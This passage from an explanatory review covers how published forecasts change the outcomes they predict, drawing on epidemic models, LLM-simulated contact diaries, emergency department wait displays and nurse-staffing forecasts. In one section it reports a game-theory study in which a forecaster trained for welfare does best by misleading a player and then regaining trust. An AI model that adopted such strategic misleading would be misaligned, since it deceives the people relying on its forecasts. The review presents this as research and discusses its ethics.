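All of these results depend on a response curve that Record and Pershing chose. In that curve, a worse outlook always lowers the target contact rate, which they acknowledge is why responding to even a bad forecast beat not responding. To support the downward slope, they compared an index of government restrictions with infection levels and found that countries tended to restrict more when infections were closer to their national maximum. But the index measures what governments ordered, which may differ from what people did, and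 nobody in that comparison was reacting to a forecast. The 8 and 12 per cent figures also come from one set of parameters, although the pattern held for others.

Besides lowering the peak, a response can aim to reduce the total number of infections. *The nexus between disease surveillance, adaptive human behavior and epidemic containment* (2025) models a surveillance system whose warnings change people's behaviour. An overly aggressive early response did not always lead to the fewest total infections. In such models, this can happen, for example, when a strong early response leaves most people susceptible and infections surge once they relax their precautions.

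### Fitting the response to real epidemics

Modellers can also estimate the response from records of past epidemics. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* (Pant, Lalovic and colleagues, 2026) fitted four models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. One model kept transmission constant, and the other three reduced it as deaths rose. If x is the daily number of deaths multiplied by the population's sensitivity to them, the first of these three multiplies transmission by e^(−x), the second by 1/(1 + x), and the third by both.

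The curves can differ greatly. At the highest sensitivity that Pant and colleagues allowed, 100 deaths a day make x equal to 5, which reduces transmission to 0.7 per cent of normal on the first curve and 17 per cent on the second. Yet each of the three curves fitted better than constant transmission in at least 18 of the 20 places, and all three did about equally well where deaths rose and fell gradually. Death counts can therefore be good evidence that contacts fell without showing the shape of the response curve.

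The model with constant transmission also erred in the same direction in all 20 places. It underestimated the basic reproduction number, which is how many people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible, typically by 1.26. It overestimated the share of people eventually infected, typically by 3 percentage points and at most by 8. The reproduction number was too low because a constant rate is fitted to both the fast early growth and the slower spread after people became careful, so it falls between the two. The share infected was too high because, without changes in behaviour, the simulated wave can end only when too few people are left to infect.

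People's reactions to the deaths around them make self-defeating forecasts harder to identify. Because of these reactions, a modeller who assumes constant contacts will tend to overestimate the final size of an epidemic even if nobody sees the forecast. A successful warning would produce an error that looks the same.

Including behaviour can improve epidemic forecasts, but not everywhere. Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, used a model in which people take up distancing when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and the benefits depend on current infections and on how many others are distancing. They estimated these incentives from 120 days of hospital data in four US states and forecast the following 60 and 90 days. In Texas, Arizona and California, the model's typical error was 31 to 56 per cent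 lower than that of a seasonal model without behaviour. In Colorado, the two models had similar errors at 60 days, and the simpler one was slightly better at 90. The seasonal pattern alone was enough to produce a second wave in Colorado, but in the other three states the simpler model predicted a rapid decline and missed the resurgence.

Such tests are still uncommon. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 review of COVID-19 models in which behaviour responds to the epidemic. Of the studies reviewed, 68 per cent fitted their models to data, but only 25 per cent compared forecasts with what happened.

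*SL-BiLEM* multiplies a baseline transmission rate by separate factors for policy, media coverage and compliance, and uses a small neural network to learn how compliance depends on recent cases. In forecasts for the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* and for influenza at a British boarding school in 1978, it had lower errors than seven other models. In a set of Illinois schools, it was a close second to a model with a simple on-off response. At the boarding school, the reported 76 per cent improvement is relative to one hybrid neural model, and the improvement over the best competitor was 62 per cent.

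A further test trained models on periods with only mild restrictions and then imposed a strict lockdown. *SL-BiLEM*'s error rose by 53 per cent, while that of a purely statistical neural network rose by 1,142 per cent, although the statistical network had been more accurate before the lockdown. *SL-BiLEM* owes some of this robustness to constraints on what it can learn. It allows compliance to change only gradually and never to fall when perceived risk rises. It therefore still assumes the direction of the response, though it learns the size.

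In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) use a language model instead of a response curve to simulate how the public responds to an epidemic. (Other researchers have AI agents play the government.) They start from diaries in which French people recorded everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. The language model receives each diary, along with the current restrictions and the state of the epidemic, and selects which of those contacts the person would keep. The remaining contacts determine who can infect whom in an epidemic model, and the projected hospital admissions go into the language model's next prompt. For the first lockdown, three language models reduced daily contacts from 12.7 per person to between 3.2 and 3.7, close to an estimate of 3.4 based on mobility data.

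Mao and colleagues then used one of these models, GPT-4o mini, to forecast admissions up to four weeks ahead from each of 13 consecutive weeks in the autumn of 2020. They graded the forecasts by the weighted interval score, which measures error in forecasts given as ranges. It penalizes both wide ranges and ranges that miss, so lower scores are better. The forecasts made with GPT-4o mini scored 1,298 on average, compared with 2,443 when the same epidemic model used the latest contact estimates from mobility data, and more than 3,000 for each of three statistical methods. The best statistical method did equally well one week ahead, so the advantage over it came entirely from forecasts two to four weeks ahead.

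The largest errors were in the forecasts from the weeks of 12 and 26 October, which extended into France's second national lockdown. Mao and colleagues had assumed in every forecast that restrictions would not change, so the language model kept generating contacts as if the country were still open. When they supplied the restrictions that the government later imposed, the average error was 2.8 per cent at one week and 21.7 per cent at four weeks. The method seems better at predicting behaviour under known restrictions than when the government changes them. If the government changes them because of the forecast, the method will fail when its forecast has the most influence.

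The language models may also have learned about the French epidemic from their training text. Mao and colleagues removed dates and the name of the disease from the prompts. They found similar results when they removed more clues or identified the epidemic. They acknowledge that a real test requires a new epidemic.

In all of these fitted models, people react to deaths, infections, news or restrictions rather than to a published forecast. The models are good evidence that behaviour feeds back into epidemics, but they can't separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the disease.

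### When people remember earlier forecasts

In Record and Pershing's simulation, people respond to each forecast as if it were their first. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) models people who remember earlier forecasts and have a reason to leave precautions to others. It uses a collective-risk game, in which a group avoids disaster only if enough members contribute to preventing it.

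Suppose an outbreak threatens 20 households, and at least 10 of them must take precautions to prevent it. If fewer than 10 do, every household has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything it has. Precautions cost a household 20 per cent of what it has. They are worth taking only if the household expects exactly nine others to take them, because otherwise its choice doesn't change the outcome.

A forecaster announces which households will take precautions, and for now everyone believes the announcement. If the forecaster names 10 households, each of them expects nine others to act and takes part, the rest stay out, and the forecast comes true. Nobody acts if the forecaster names 15, because every household concludes that enough others will, or if the forecaster names five, because the effort then seems hopeless. The forecaster then retrains on what happened and predicts that nobody will take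 precautions, and this forecast remains correct from then on.

This forecast is performatively stable and perfectly accurate, and it leaves all 20 households exposed. Retraining leads to it from any initial forecast other than 10. Góis and colleagues prove that, when everyone in one large group trusts the forecaster, retraining from a random starting forecast almost always ends with nobody cooperating. The game is harsher than most epidemics, since real precautions also protect the people who take them, even if few others do. But it shows that an agency can't assume its forecasts are harmless just because they are accurate.

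In the fuller version of the game, trust depends on the forecaster's record. Each player compares how well the forecaster predicted the neighbours' actions with how well the player did, and updates their trust by Bayes' rule. Suppose a player starts with 50 per cent trust. The forecaster gives a 90 per cent chance that a neighbour will cooperate, the player would have said 50 per cent, and the neighbour does not cooperate. The player's trust falls to 17 per cent, then to 4 per cent after a second miss of the same kind.

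Góis and colleagues simulated 20 players on a network over 20 rounds. A forecaster trained for accuracy brought about very little cooperation unless success required only a small share of players to cooperate. Training the forecaster for the players' welfare produced more cooperation but less accurate forecasts. In a chain of three players, the best strategy for welfare was to mislead the middle player, which lost some trust each time, and then regain trust by correctly predicting something surprising. However, training for welfare required knowing how the players made their decisions, and no health agency knows this about its public.

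### What the experiments measured

Like Record and Pershing, *SL-BiLEM* assumes that a worse outlook makes people more careful. Several experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic bear on that assumption because they gave randomly chosen people different information about the disease.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of American participants, run in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days. In the first study, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the past five days. Their estimates rose in almost a straight line, and on average they underestimated the growth by 46 per cent.

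In the second study, some participants first read a short warning that people tend to overlook this doubling. They gave more realistic estimates than the control group and were more supportive of social distancing. The third study came closest to showing people a forecast. All participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then predicted the number 15 days later. Doubling every three days multiplies the number by 32 in that time, but someone who adds the same amount every three days reaches only six times the current number. Participants told to work through four intermediate dates gave final estimates 173 per cent higher than those who answered in one step, and were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

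The p-values for support were 0.019 and 0.024, so differences at least this large would arise in about 2 of 100 studies if the instructions had no effect. This is reasonable evidence that support rose, but a modeller can't tell from p-values how much it rose. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, also found that a brief lesson on exponential growth reduced the misjudgement and increased approval of distancing measures. Both studies measured opinions about policy, and people can approve of a lockdown without changing how often they go out.

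In *When behavioural science can make a difference in times of COVID-19*, Krpan, Makki and colleagues (2020) came closer to measuring behaviour. They assigned 2,637 people in the UK and the US to one of four interventions or a control group, and asked them a day later what they had done. Among people who had begun distancing fairly recently, an information-based intervention increased compliance, and they went out less often and for fewer hours. Among people who had started early, the interventions tended to backfire, and some reduced compliance.

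These results are limited evidence because participants reported their own behaviour and the effects appeared only in some groups. With four interventions and many behaviours to compare, some differences will arise by chance. If the effects are real, the same message can change different people's behaviour in opposite directions, which a single curve for the whole population would not show.

Other research suggests that a worse outlook might make people less careful by making them fatalistic. Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, define fatalism as the belief that one's actions have little or no effect on important outcomes. They argue that an invisible virus, which people often catch without knowing where, can easily produce this belief. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* describes their American experiment. One message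 made readers more fatalistic by arguing that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts to slow it might do more harm than good. Another made readers less fatalistic by stressing that such efforts worked and that people were in it together.

More fatalistic participants were also less inclined to support measures against the virus. This last link is a correlation, and people who already disliked the measures may have turned to fatalism to justify their view. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, which reviews this work, also reports a finding by Akesson and colleagues that the more infectious people believed COVID-19 to be, the less willing they were to take preventive measures. The simulations assume the opposite, although this finding too concerns willingness and not observed behaviour.

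The findings of Lammers and of Akesson are compatible. People who learn that cases double every three days may want to slow the spread, while those who think everyone will eventually be infected may see no reason to try. If so, people's response to a forecast depends on whether they believe they can still change the outcome, and an agency can influence that belief through what it publishes with the forecast.

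These experiments offer some evidence about the direction of people's response to forecasts but almost none about its size or speed, so they can't be used to estimate Record and Pershing's curve. To do that, researchers would have to show different groups forecasts of different heights and measure how much and how quickly each group cut its contacts. The same measurements would help to estimate the sensitivity ε, on which the convergence of retraining depends.

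### Whether a forecaster may overstate

If a worse forecast always makes people more careful, an exaggerated forecast can save lives. Record and Pershing ask whether an accurate forecast is still better when a more dire one would motivate a stronger response. They leave the question open, but suggest that a self-defeating forecast might be desirable when the goal is to change behaviour, and that people should judge a forecast on more than its accuracy.

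The design of their simulation favours exaggeration. It measures success only by the peak, ignoring closed schools and lost wages, and it assumes that a higher forecast never increases contacts. Fatalism would change the result. In the earlier influenza example, each additional admission in the forecast prevented half an admission, and a forecast of 80 a day was correct. Suppose this pattern continues up to a forecast of 100, but above that people start to give up on precautions, so that each further admission in the forecast adds half an admission. A forecast of 100 then leads to 70 admissions, 10 fewer than the honest forecast of 80. But a forecast of 120 leads to 80 again, and one of 160 leads to 100. An agency that doesn't know where people start to give up can't tell whether exaggerating will help.

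The usual argument against overstating a forecast is that it erodes trust. Record and Pershing note that the question becomes harder when a forecast is one of a series and trust builds up over time, but their model does not carry trust from one forecast to the next. In the game that Góis and colleagues study, players soon ignore a forecaster who is repeatedly wrong, so any benefit from exaggerating in one wave may be lost in the next. This argument also relies on a modelling assumption, because the experiments above gave people information only once and did not track their trust over a series of forecasts.

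The trust argument also creates a problem for honest forecasters, because players in the game penalize a successful warning as heavily as a mistaken one. Conditional forecasts could avoid this problem. Góis and colleagues agree that presenting several scenarios is more transparent, but warn that the public may ignore an overly complex message.

They rule out deliberately publishing a wrong prediction as unethical, but they don't think accuracy alone decides what a forecaster should publish. They draw on the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's distinction between two ways of dealing with a model that changes the outcome it predicts. On the appraisal view, people should judge the model partly by its effects, such as the deaths its warning prevented. This requires someone to decide how to weigh lives against individual freedom, and a forecaster has no special authority to do so. On the mitigation view,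 the forecaster should build the public's response into the model and aim for a stable, accurate forecast. This is less neutral than it sounds, because in the game it usually leads to the outcome in which nobody takes precautions.

A forecaster can sometimes improve the outcome without misleading anyone. Among the 20 households, a forecast that 10 will take precautions would come true if published, and so would a forecast that none will. A forecaster who knows this and publishes the forecast of 10 is being truthful, but is also choosing to have 10 households take precautions instead of none.

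## Published emergency department waits and where patients go

The pandemic experiments mostly recorded opinions and intentions. Emergency departments that publish their waiting times provide better evidence, because researchers can see where people went after a published wait changed. Many health systems now post these waits on websites and apps, partly so that patients with less serious problems will choose a quieter department.

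People deciding whether to go to an emergency department read its posted wait as a forecast of how long they will wait when they arrive, but hospitals usually calculate it from waits that have already ended. Park, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Sensitivity to Emergency Department Waiting Time Announcements*, studied the system in Hong Kong, where the Hospital Authority runs all public hospitals. At the time, the Authority posted a new figure every 15 minutes. It was the 95th percentile of waits among patients whom doctors had first seen in the past three hours, meaning that 95 per cent of them had waited that long or less. On the website, the Authority called this a "reference waiting time" and warned that it was not an estimate of the current wait, but patients had no other figure to use.

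The information can be much older than three hours. A patient who saw a doctor two hours ago after waiting five hours joined the queue seven hours ago. The department may have emptied or filled up since then.

If patients respond to a posted wait, it tends to be self-defeating. When the posted wait is long, some people go elsewhere, which shortens the queue. The reverse happens when it is short.

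### What a longer posted wait does

The effect of a posted wait is hard to isolate because departments with long posted waits are usually also more crowded. Strobel (2023), in *Waiting for Dr. Godot*, separated the effect of the posted wait from that of crowding in Niagara, Ontario, where one health system runs three full emergency departments and two smaller urgent care centres. A machine learning model predicts the wait at each site every six minutes, to the minute or finer, but the public sees only a figure rounded to a multiple of 30 minutes. For example, a prediction of 56 minutes appears as 30, while one of 58 appears as 60. Strobel compared sites just below such a cut-off with sites just above it, which were about equally busy but had posted waits 30 minutes apart.

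Within three hours, an extra 30 minutes on the display reduced the number of people waiting by about 15 per cent at the urgent care centres and 2 per cent at the full emergency departments. These sites were often quiet, so the reductions were only 0.4 and 0.1 of a patient. At the urgent care centres, the least urgent patients responded most. Their number fell by 25 per cent after 90 minutes, while the number in the two most urgent categories did not change significantly.

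This suggests that patients have a rough idea of how ill they are. But when the posted wait was about four hours, sicker patients stayed away too. At that level, Strobel's estimates imply that a 10 per cent longer posted wait leads to 5 per cent fewer of the less urgent patients and 20 per cent fewer of the most urgent. The estimates are noisy, and the study did not track the patients who stayed away.

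The two groups of sites may also have differed in ways other than the display, which weakens the comparison. For unknown reasons, the software produced more predictions just above the cut-offs than just below them. Within three minutes of the one-hour cut-off, 5,089 predictions were above it and 852 below. Screens in the waiting rooms show the same figures, so some of the effect may come from patients who arrived, saw the number and left. The published version, *Who responds to longer wait times?* (2024), reports the same main results.

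Strobel could not tell where the missing patients went. *Do Patients Respond to Posted Emergency Department Wait Times* (Strobel, Ren and colleagues, 2021) found some evidence from nearby Hamilton that they go to other departments. After the city launched a website with waiting times, a 60-minute rise in a site's wait was associated with 10 per cent fewer arrivals there over the next hour and more arrivals at other sites. This pattern appeared only when waits were very long.

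Xie and Youash (2011) provide only weak evidence that publishing emergency department waits shifts patients to the department with the shorter wait. In *The effects of publishing emergency department wait time on patient utilization patterns*, they compared two departments in London, Ontario, before and after a website began publishing their average waits, updated once a day. They concluded that patients had shifted, but the two terms in their model that test for this have p-values of 0.14 and 0.84, so their data are also compatible with no shift.

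The Niagara figures show how much publishing waits can throw off a hospital's own forecasts. If a forecast of the number of people waiting is wrong by 20 per cent, a 2 per cent response to the display explains little of the error at a full emergency department, but a 15 per cent response could explain most of it at an urgent care centre.

### How many patients choose by the posted wait

Park and colleagues had much more data, with over 1.3 million visits to 17 public emergency departments in Hong Kong. They left out patients who came by ambulance, because crews normally drive to the nearest department, and patients in the two most urgent categories. Their model treats each remaining visit as a choice among the five departments nearest to the patient's home, and gives each department a score:

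score = general appeal − a × distance − b × posted wait

The model also subtracts a penalty if the patient has to cross the harbour. The higher a department's score compared with the others, the more likely the patient is to choose it. The model divides patients into an insensitive group, for whom b is zero, and a sensitive group, for whom b is estimated from the data. The ratio b/a is the number of extra kilometres a sensitive patient would travel to save an hour of waiting.

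A department's distance and general appeal stay the same from hour to hour, but its posted wait changes. If people from one district go to a more distant department more often when the nearest one posts a long wait, the model attributes this to sensitivity to waits. It can also distinguish a few very sensitive patients from many slightly sensitive ones. A moderate difference in waits redirects nearly all of the very sensitive patients, so a larger difference redirects few more, whereas each further hour continues to redirect people in a slightly sensitive population. Repeat visits help identify the sensitive group, because a patient who chooses the shorter wait several times probably belongs to it.

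Park and colleagues estimated that 3.1 per cent of patients were sensitive to the posted wait, and that these patients would travel an extra 4.8 km to wait an hour less. Urgent patients were less likely to be sensitive than less urgent ones, but the urgent patients who were sensitive disliked waiting more.

These figures could be biased for three reasons. Park and colleagues did not know where patients set out from, so they used the centre of each patient's home district. Someone who fell ill at work and went to the department nearest their workplace would seem to have ignored distance, which could make the 4.8 km figure too high. The researchers also assumed that patients checked the website two updates before registering, so a patient who registered at 13:47 would have seen the wait posted at 13:15. If many patients checked at other times, the model would understate their response. Finally,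 anything that makes a department temporarily more popular also lengthens its posted wait, which could make it look as if fewer patients avoid long waits than actually do.

The model also assumes that everyone who needs emergency care goes to a department, however long the waits, so it misses people who see a long wait and stay at home, as some seem to have done in Niagara. It cannot distinguish patients who never saw the website from those who saw it and ignored it. Park and colleagues found no response to posted waits when they applied a simpler version of the model to ambulance patients, who rarely choose their department. This result supports the model, and 3.1 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the share of patients who switched departments because of the posted wait, but the share who responded in any way may be higher.

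Park and colleagues then simulated raising the sensitive share to 15.0 per cent and calculating the posted wait from the past hour instead of the past three. The average wait fell by 4.6 per cent, and the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor fell by 8.5 per cent. But they warn that a large sensitive share can do harm if the information is old.

### When patients follow old information

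Suppose two equally good departments, A and B, can each treat 50 patients in a three-hour window, and 100 patients in total seek care in each window. Of these, 40 are sensitive to posted waits and go to whichever department last posted the shorter one. The other 60 ignore the website and split evenly between the two departments.

If A last posted a slightly shorter wait, it gets 70 patients and B gets 30. A can treat only 50, so 20 are still waiting at the end of the window, and A now posts the longer wait. In the next window, all 40 sensitive patients go to B, so A gets 30 patients and B gets 70. A clears its backlog while B builds one. The split keeps alternating between 70/30 and 30/70, and 20 patients are left waiting at the end of every window, although the departments could treat everyone on time if patients divided evenly. The sensitive patients do worst, because the department they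 choose always ends up with the longer queue.

With only 3 sensitive patients, the other 97 divide about evenly, and the split swings on average between 51.5/48.5 and 48.5/51.5, which hardly anyone would notice. Hong Kong's system may therefore do little harm mainly because so few people use it.

Posting the last window's wait amounts to retraining a forecast every three hours, and as with the influenza forecasts, the swings die out if the response is weak enough. Here, a tiny difference in waits moves all 40 sensitive patients. Real patients also consider distance, so a small difference moves only some of them. (Hospitals that all follow the same AI advisor could produce similar swings.)

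Dong, Yom-Tov and Yom-Tov (2019), in *The Impact of Delay Announcements on Hospital Network Coordination and Waiting Times*, found evidence that patients in the United States consider posted emergency department waits when they choose a hospital, and that this can spread patients more evenly and shorten waits. In their simulations, the benefit depended on how sensitive patients were to waiting, how busy the hospitals were, how much the hospitals differed and how the posted waits were estimated. If patients were sensitive to waiting and hospitals posted averages of past waits, the load could shift back and forth between hospitals and the average wait could rise.

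Dong and colleagues also found evidence suggesting that such oscillations occur in real US hospital networks. Kurczy (2019), in *Improving Hospital Operations, Bed by Bed*, reports that their analysis covered more than 200 hospitals and that hospitals usually posted a four-hour moving average. The evidence of oscillation is hard to reconcile with the Hong Kong estimate. If only 3 per cent of US patients chose by the posted wait, the swings would be very small. Either many more of them do so, or something besides the posted waits contributes to the oscillation.

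### Fresher waits and predicted waits

More frequent updates reduce the swing. Suppose that in the example with 40 sensitive patients, each department posts a new wait four times per window, based only on the latest quarter. Each quarter brings 25 patients, of whom 10 are sensitive, and each department can treat 12.5. The favoured department gets 17.5 patients and the other gets 7.5. The split is still 70 to 30, but it reverses before a large queue can form, so only 5 patients are left waiting instead of 20.

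A prediction based on the current queue can do better still. As sensitive patients arrive at A, its predicted wait rises until B looks equally good, and the 40 split about evenly. Some swing remains unless the prediction also accounts for patients on their way, who aren't in the queue yet.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of announced wait time information on emergency department overcrowding mitigation*, simulated how posted waits affect the three public emergency departments on Hong Kong Island, using records of 317,519 visits in 2019. They varied the share of walk-in patients who used the posted wait, how the departments calculated it and how often they updated it. With perfect predictions in real time, the average wait fell from 78 minutes when nobody used them to 56 minutes when all walk-in patients did. Waits fell even at the least crowded department.

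The 95th percentile of recent waits, which Hong Kong's hospitals posted, lowered the average wait by 9 per cent when 10 per cent of walk-in patients used it. Beyond about 20 per cent, further use made crowding worse, and when everyone used it, the average wait was 96 per cent higher than with no information. Updating it in real time did not prevent this. By contrast, linear regression and a neural network, which predicted waits from several variables, kept the average wait within 4 per cent of what perfect predictions achieved. Updating these predictions every five minutes worked almost as well as updating them continuously. With updates every 30 minutes, even the neural network's benefit shrank slightly once many patients used its predictions.

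A high percentile can also exaggerate the difference between departments. Suppose the median wait, which half of patients stay below, is 60 minutes at one department and 70 at another, but the 95th percentiles are four and five hours. Someone who takes the posted 95th percentiles literally might travel an extra 50 minutes to save an hour, when the typical saving is 10 minutes. Park and colleagues found that posting the median would improve on posting the 95th percentile.

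As more people used the simpler methods, the methods' errors first fell and then rose, while the errors of the regression and the neural network stayed fairly steady. A hospital therefore can't choose a method just by testing it on records from before patients saw its predictions.

The simulation probably overstates the danger of herding. Zou and colleagues assume that patients who use the system add the posted wait to their travel time and choose the lowest total, even if it saves only a minute. The simulated departments also treat patients in order of arrival, whereas real ones treat urgent patients first. The 20 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide to when a campaign to promote the website might backfire.

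Hong Kong has since changed its display to show the median and 95th percentile waits for different levels of urgency, according to Ouyang and Zhang's *Beyond Crisis Management*. In an example from The Standard's *Hospital Authority revamps AE waiting time system to show category based estimates*, half of the urgent patients at one hospital could expect to see a doctor within 14 minutes, and most within 56.

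Ouyang and Zhang expect the new display to spread patients more evenly, but say this still needs testing with data on where patients go. Simply comparing visits before and after the change could mislead, because the Hospital Authority also planned to raise the emergency department fee from HK$180 to HK$400 in January 2026 for all but the two most urgent categories. The higher fee would deter many of the patients most likely to check the website.

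## Staffing and bed forecasts in working hospitals

Most hospital forecasts go to nurse leaders, bed managers and the staff who open overflow space, and patients never see them. Different decisions require forecasts of different quantities. Hospitals use forecasts of arrivals mainly to schedule nurses. The nurse in charge uses a forecast of the census, the number of patients present, to estimate how many people will need care later in the shift. *Emergency Department Optimization and Load Prediction in Hospitals* (2021) describes models that forecast the census two, four and eight hours ahead, with a new forecast every 15 minutes. Separate models forecast arrivals at each level of urgency, because sicker patients need more staff.

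Some hospitals forecast how many people will be in the waiting room so they can open extra space before it fills. Wards use forecasts of admissions from the emergency department to decide how many beds to prepare.

If analysts will retrain the model on newer records, arrivals are safer to forecast than the census or the number of patients waiting, because staffing hardly affects arrivals.

### Why a retrained census forecast can leave too few nurses

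Suppose 10 patients an hour arrive at an emergency department that usually has 13 nurses, and each patient stays six hours. By Little's law, the census is 60 patients. A model forecasts 60, so the manager, who wants one nurse for every four patients, schedules 15. The extra nurses cut the average stay to five hours and the census to 50.

Analysts then retrain the model on these days, and it forecasts 50. The manager divides by four again and schedules 13 nurses. Stays lengthen to six hours, and the census returns to 60, too many patients for 13 nurses. The retrained model fit the days it learned from, but all of those days had 15 nurses.

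If the census changes in a straight line between these two points, each additional patient in the forecast lowers the actual census by one. A forecast of 55 would then come true, but retraining never reaches it because the forecasts alternate between 60 and 50, which is the borderline case of the convergence theorem for retraining. At a census of 55, the manager's ratio is consistent with the forecast, but patients might still be waiting too long, so 55 is not necessarily a good target.

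A model of arrivals would forecast 10 an hour throughout, whatever the manager did. The manager would then have to convert arrivals into a number of nurses. If each patient needs 1.1 hours of a nurse's time, 10 arrivals an hour keep 11 nurses busy on average, but the department needs more than 11 because patients don't arrive evenly. A common rule adds a margin proportional to the square root of the workload. With a multiplier of one, the margin is 3.3, and rounding up gives 15 nurses.

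This calculation doesn't use the census, but the figure of 1.1 hours also comes from past records and could change if nurses hurry when they are short-staffed.

### Scheduling nurses in two stages

*Prediction-Driven Surge Planning with Application to Emergency Department Nurse Staffing* (Hu, Chan and Dong, 2025) presents a staffing method based on forecasts of patient arrivals. Hospitals usually set a base level of staffing several weeks ahead, so that nurses can plan their lives. A few hours before a shift, a manager who expects a surge can call in more nurses at higher pay. Base nurses are cheaper, but the hospital commits to them when it knows little more than the day of the week and whether the shift is day or night. By the time it calls in surge nurses, it also knows the weather forecast and how crowded the department is.

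The value of waiting depends on how much the arrival rate varies from one shift to another. Hu, Chan and Dong write the rate for a shift as

Λ = λ + λ^α × X

where λ (lambda) is the average rate for that type of shift, X is a random quantity that averages zero, and α (alpha) sets how fast the variation grows with the size of the department. Even if the rate were known exactly, the number of arrivals would vary by chance by about the square root of λ. If α is below one half, this chance variation dominates and surge nurses save little, since no forecast can remove it. If α is above one half, the shifts themselves differ enough for a late forecast to be useful.

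Hu, Chan and Dong estimated α at 0.769 for one New York emergency department. If λ is 100, chance alone produces variation of about 10, while differences between shifts produce variation of about 35 times the scale of X. Under their method, the manager sets base staffing to cover average demand plus a margin for uncertainty about the rate. When the late forecast arrives, the manager adds surge nurses if base staffing falls short of the predicted workload plus a square-root margin.

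In simulations of the New York department, the method cut annual staffing costs by 10 to 16 per cent, or $2 million to $3 million, while keeping the average wait below 30 minutes. The larger saving was relative to an established staffing rule. The main version of the theory assumes that the late forecast gives the exact arrival rate, but the paper also analyses forecasts with errors.

### The method in use

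Hu and colleagues then tried the method in the large American department whose nurse leaders received a forecast by email each morning. They compared 57 days of ordinary staffing, starting on 2 May 2022, with the next 69 days, when the department used the new method. The department saw 245 patients a day in the first period and 249 in the second.

After adjustment for arrivals, crowding and waits, nurse staffing cost $162 less per hour in the second period, which would amount to $1.4 million a year. The average wait rose from 29 to 33 minutes, a statistically significant increase. Length of stay and the share of patients who left without being seen did not change significantly.

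It is doubtful that the forecasts produced the saving. The average number of surge nurses on duty fell from 10.0 to 7.5 while base nurses stayed at 11.1, so the total fell from 21.1 to 18.6. The method had recommended 3.5 more than that, or about 22.1 nurses, which is one more than the department had before. If the hospital had found all the recommended nurses, it would probably have spent more on staff than in the first period.

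For day shifts, nurse leaders reported following the recommendation only 17 per cent of the time and being unable to find enough nurses 41 per cent of the time. A saving of $162 for 2.5 fewer nurses is about $65 per nurse-hour, so the shortage of nurses could account for the whole saving. Some of it may also have come from a change in the mix of staff, because the share of hours worked by travel nurses, who are on temporary contracts, fell from 27 to 19 per cent.

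Hu and colleagues also report that each nurse missing from the recommended level added two minutes to a patient's wait. Their regression holds constant the numbers of base and surge nurses on duty, so the two minutes is how much longer patients waited when staffing was the same but the recommendation was one nurse higher, presumably because the method expected a busier day. For one more surge nurse with the recommendation unchanged, the regression coefficients imply a wait only about 0.8 minutes shorter.

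Forecasts made the day before were only slightly more accurate than the earlier ones used to set base staffing, with a typical error of 12.1 per cent compared with 13.4 per cent. More complex machine learning models did no better than linear regression. With such a small gain in accuracy, a hospital can't expect to save as much as one that knew the arrival rate exactly.

The nurse shortage hardly affected these forecasts of arrivals, but a census model retrained on that summer's data would have learned from 69 days of understaffing. Without data on how many nurses were on duty, it would have treated the resulting crowding as normal.

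Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, cite this trial as an example of a capable staffing tool used to cut labour costs, subject to limits on recorded measures of patient flow. They worry about patients who get worse without affecting those measures in time. The trial found no sign of such harm, but it mainly measured costs and delays, so it could easily have missed it.

### Three ways to choose a staffing level

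*Prediction-Driven Staffing for Emergency Departments*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, compares three ways of turning predictions into staffing levels, using real arrival patterns. One forecasts the census and divides it by a fixed number of patients per nurse, as the manager in the earlier example did. This method ignores how staffing affects the queue, and its feedback can be delayed. For example, if too few nurses work in the morning, a queue builds up and raises the afternoon forecast, but the extra nurses arrive after patients have waited for hours.

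A second method learns how crowded the department becomes at each staffing level and chooses the level with the lowest total cost of staff and congestion. In the earlier example, it could learn that 13 nurses lead to a census of 60 and 15 nurses to a census of 50. Retraining would then do no harm, provided the records include both staffing levels on otherwise similar days. The method did well when conditions matched those in training, but it could fail when they changed. A model trained only on 10 arrivals an hour might make large errors in a winter with 14.

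A department's staffing habits can also bias the second method's results. If managers call in more nurses only on bad days, the records will show more nurses alongside more crowding. A model that lacks some of the information the managers used could wrongly predict that adding nurses makes crowding worse.

The third method uses a queueing model to calculate the waits at each staffing level from arrivals and treatment times. It usually gave the best results when the model described the department correctly. Because the model represents how queues form, it can estimate waits at staffing levels the hospital has never tried, but its estimates can be wrong if it misrepresents the department. In Hu and colleagues' trial, admitted patients waited more than four hours for a ward bed after their emergency treatment had ended. A model that treated nurses as the only bottleneck would overestimate how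 much extra emergency nurses could shorten waits in such a department. The comparison includes a diagnostic tool for detecting a misspecified queueing model.

A hospital can use machine learning to forecast arrivals and a separate queueing model to choose the number of nurses. Keeping the two separate makes the forecast easy to check and lets people examine the assumptions about staffing.

### Opening extra space before the waiting room fills

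Many hospitals have a full capacity protocol, a plan for the whole hospital to free up beds and staff when the emergency department is overcrowded. Staff usually activate it after the crowding has started. Aram, Vural and colleagues (2026) simulated a year in a large American emergency department to test whether staff could reduce crowding by activating the protocol sooner, based on a forecast of how many patients would be waiting (*Do Machine Learning-Guided Proactive Full Capacity Protocols Mitigate Emergency Department Overcrowding?*).

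In the simulation, the protocol takes three hours to set up, adds 10 hallway beds and five temporary nurses, and cancels transfers from other hospitals. The reactive version starts when the number of people waiting reaches a threshold. The proactive version can start when the number predicted for six hours later is above that threshold for two hours in a row.

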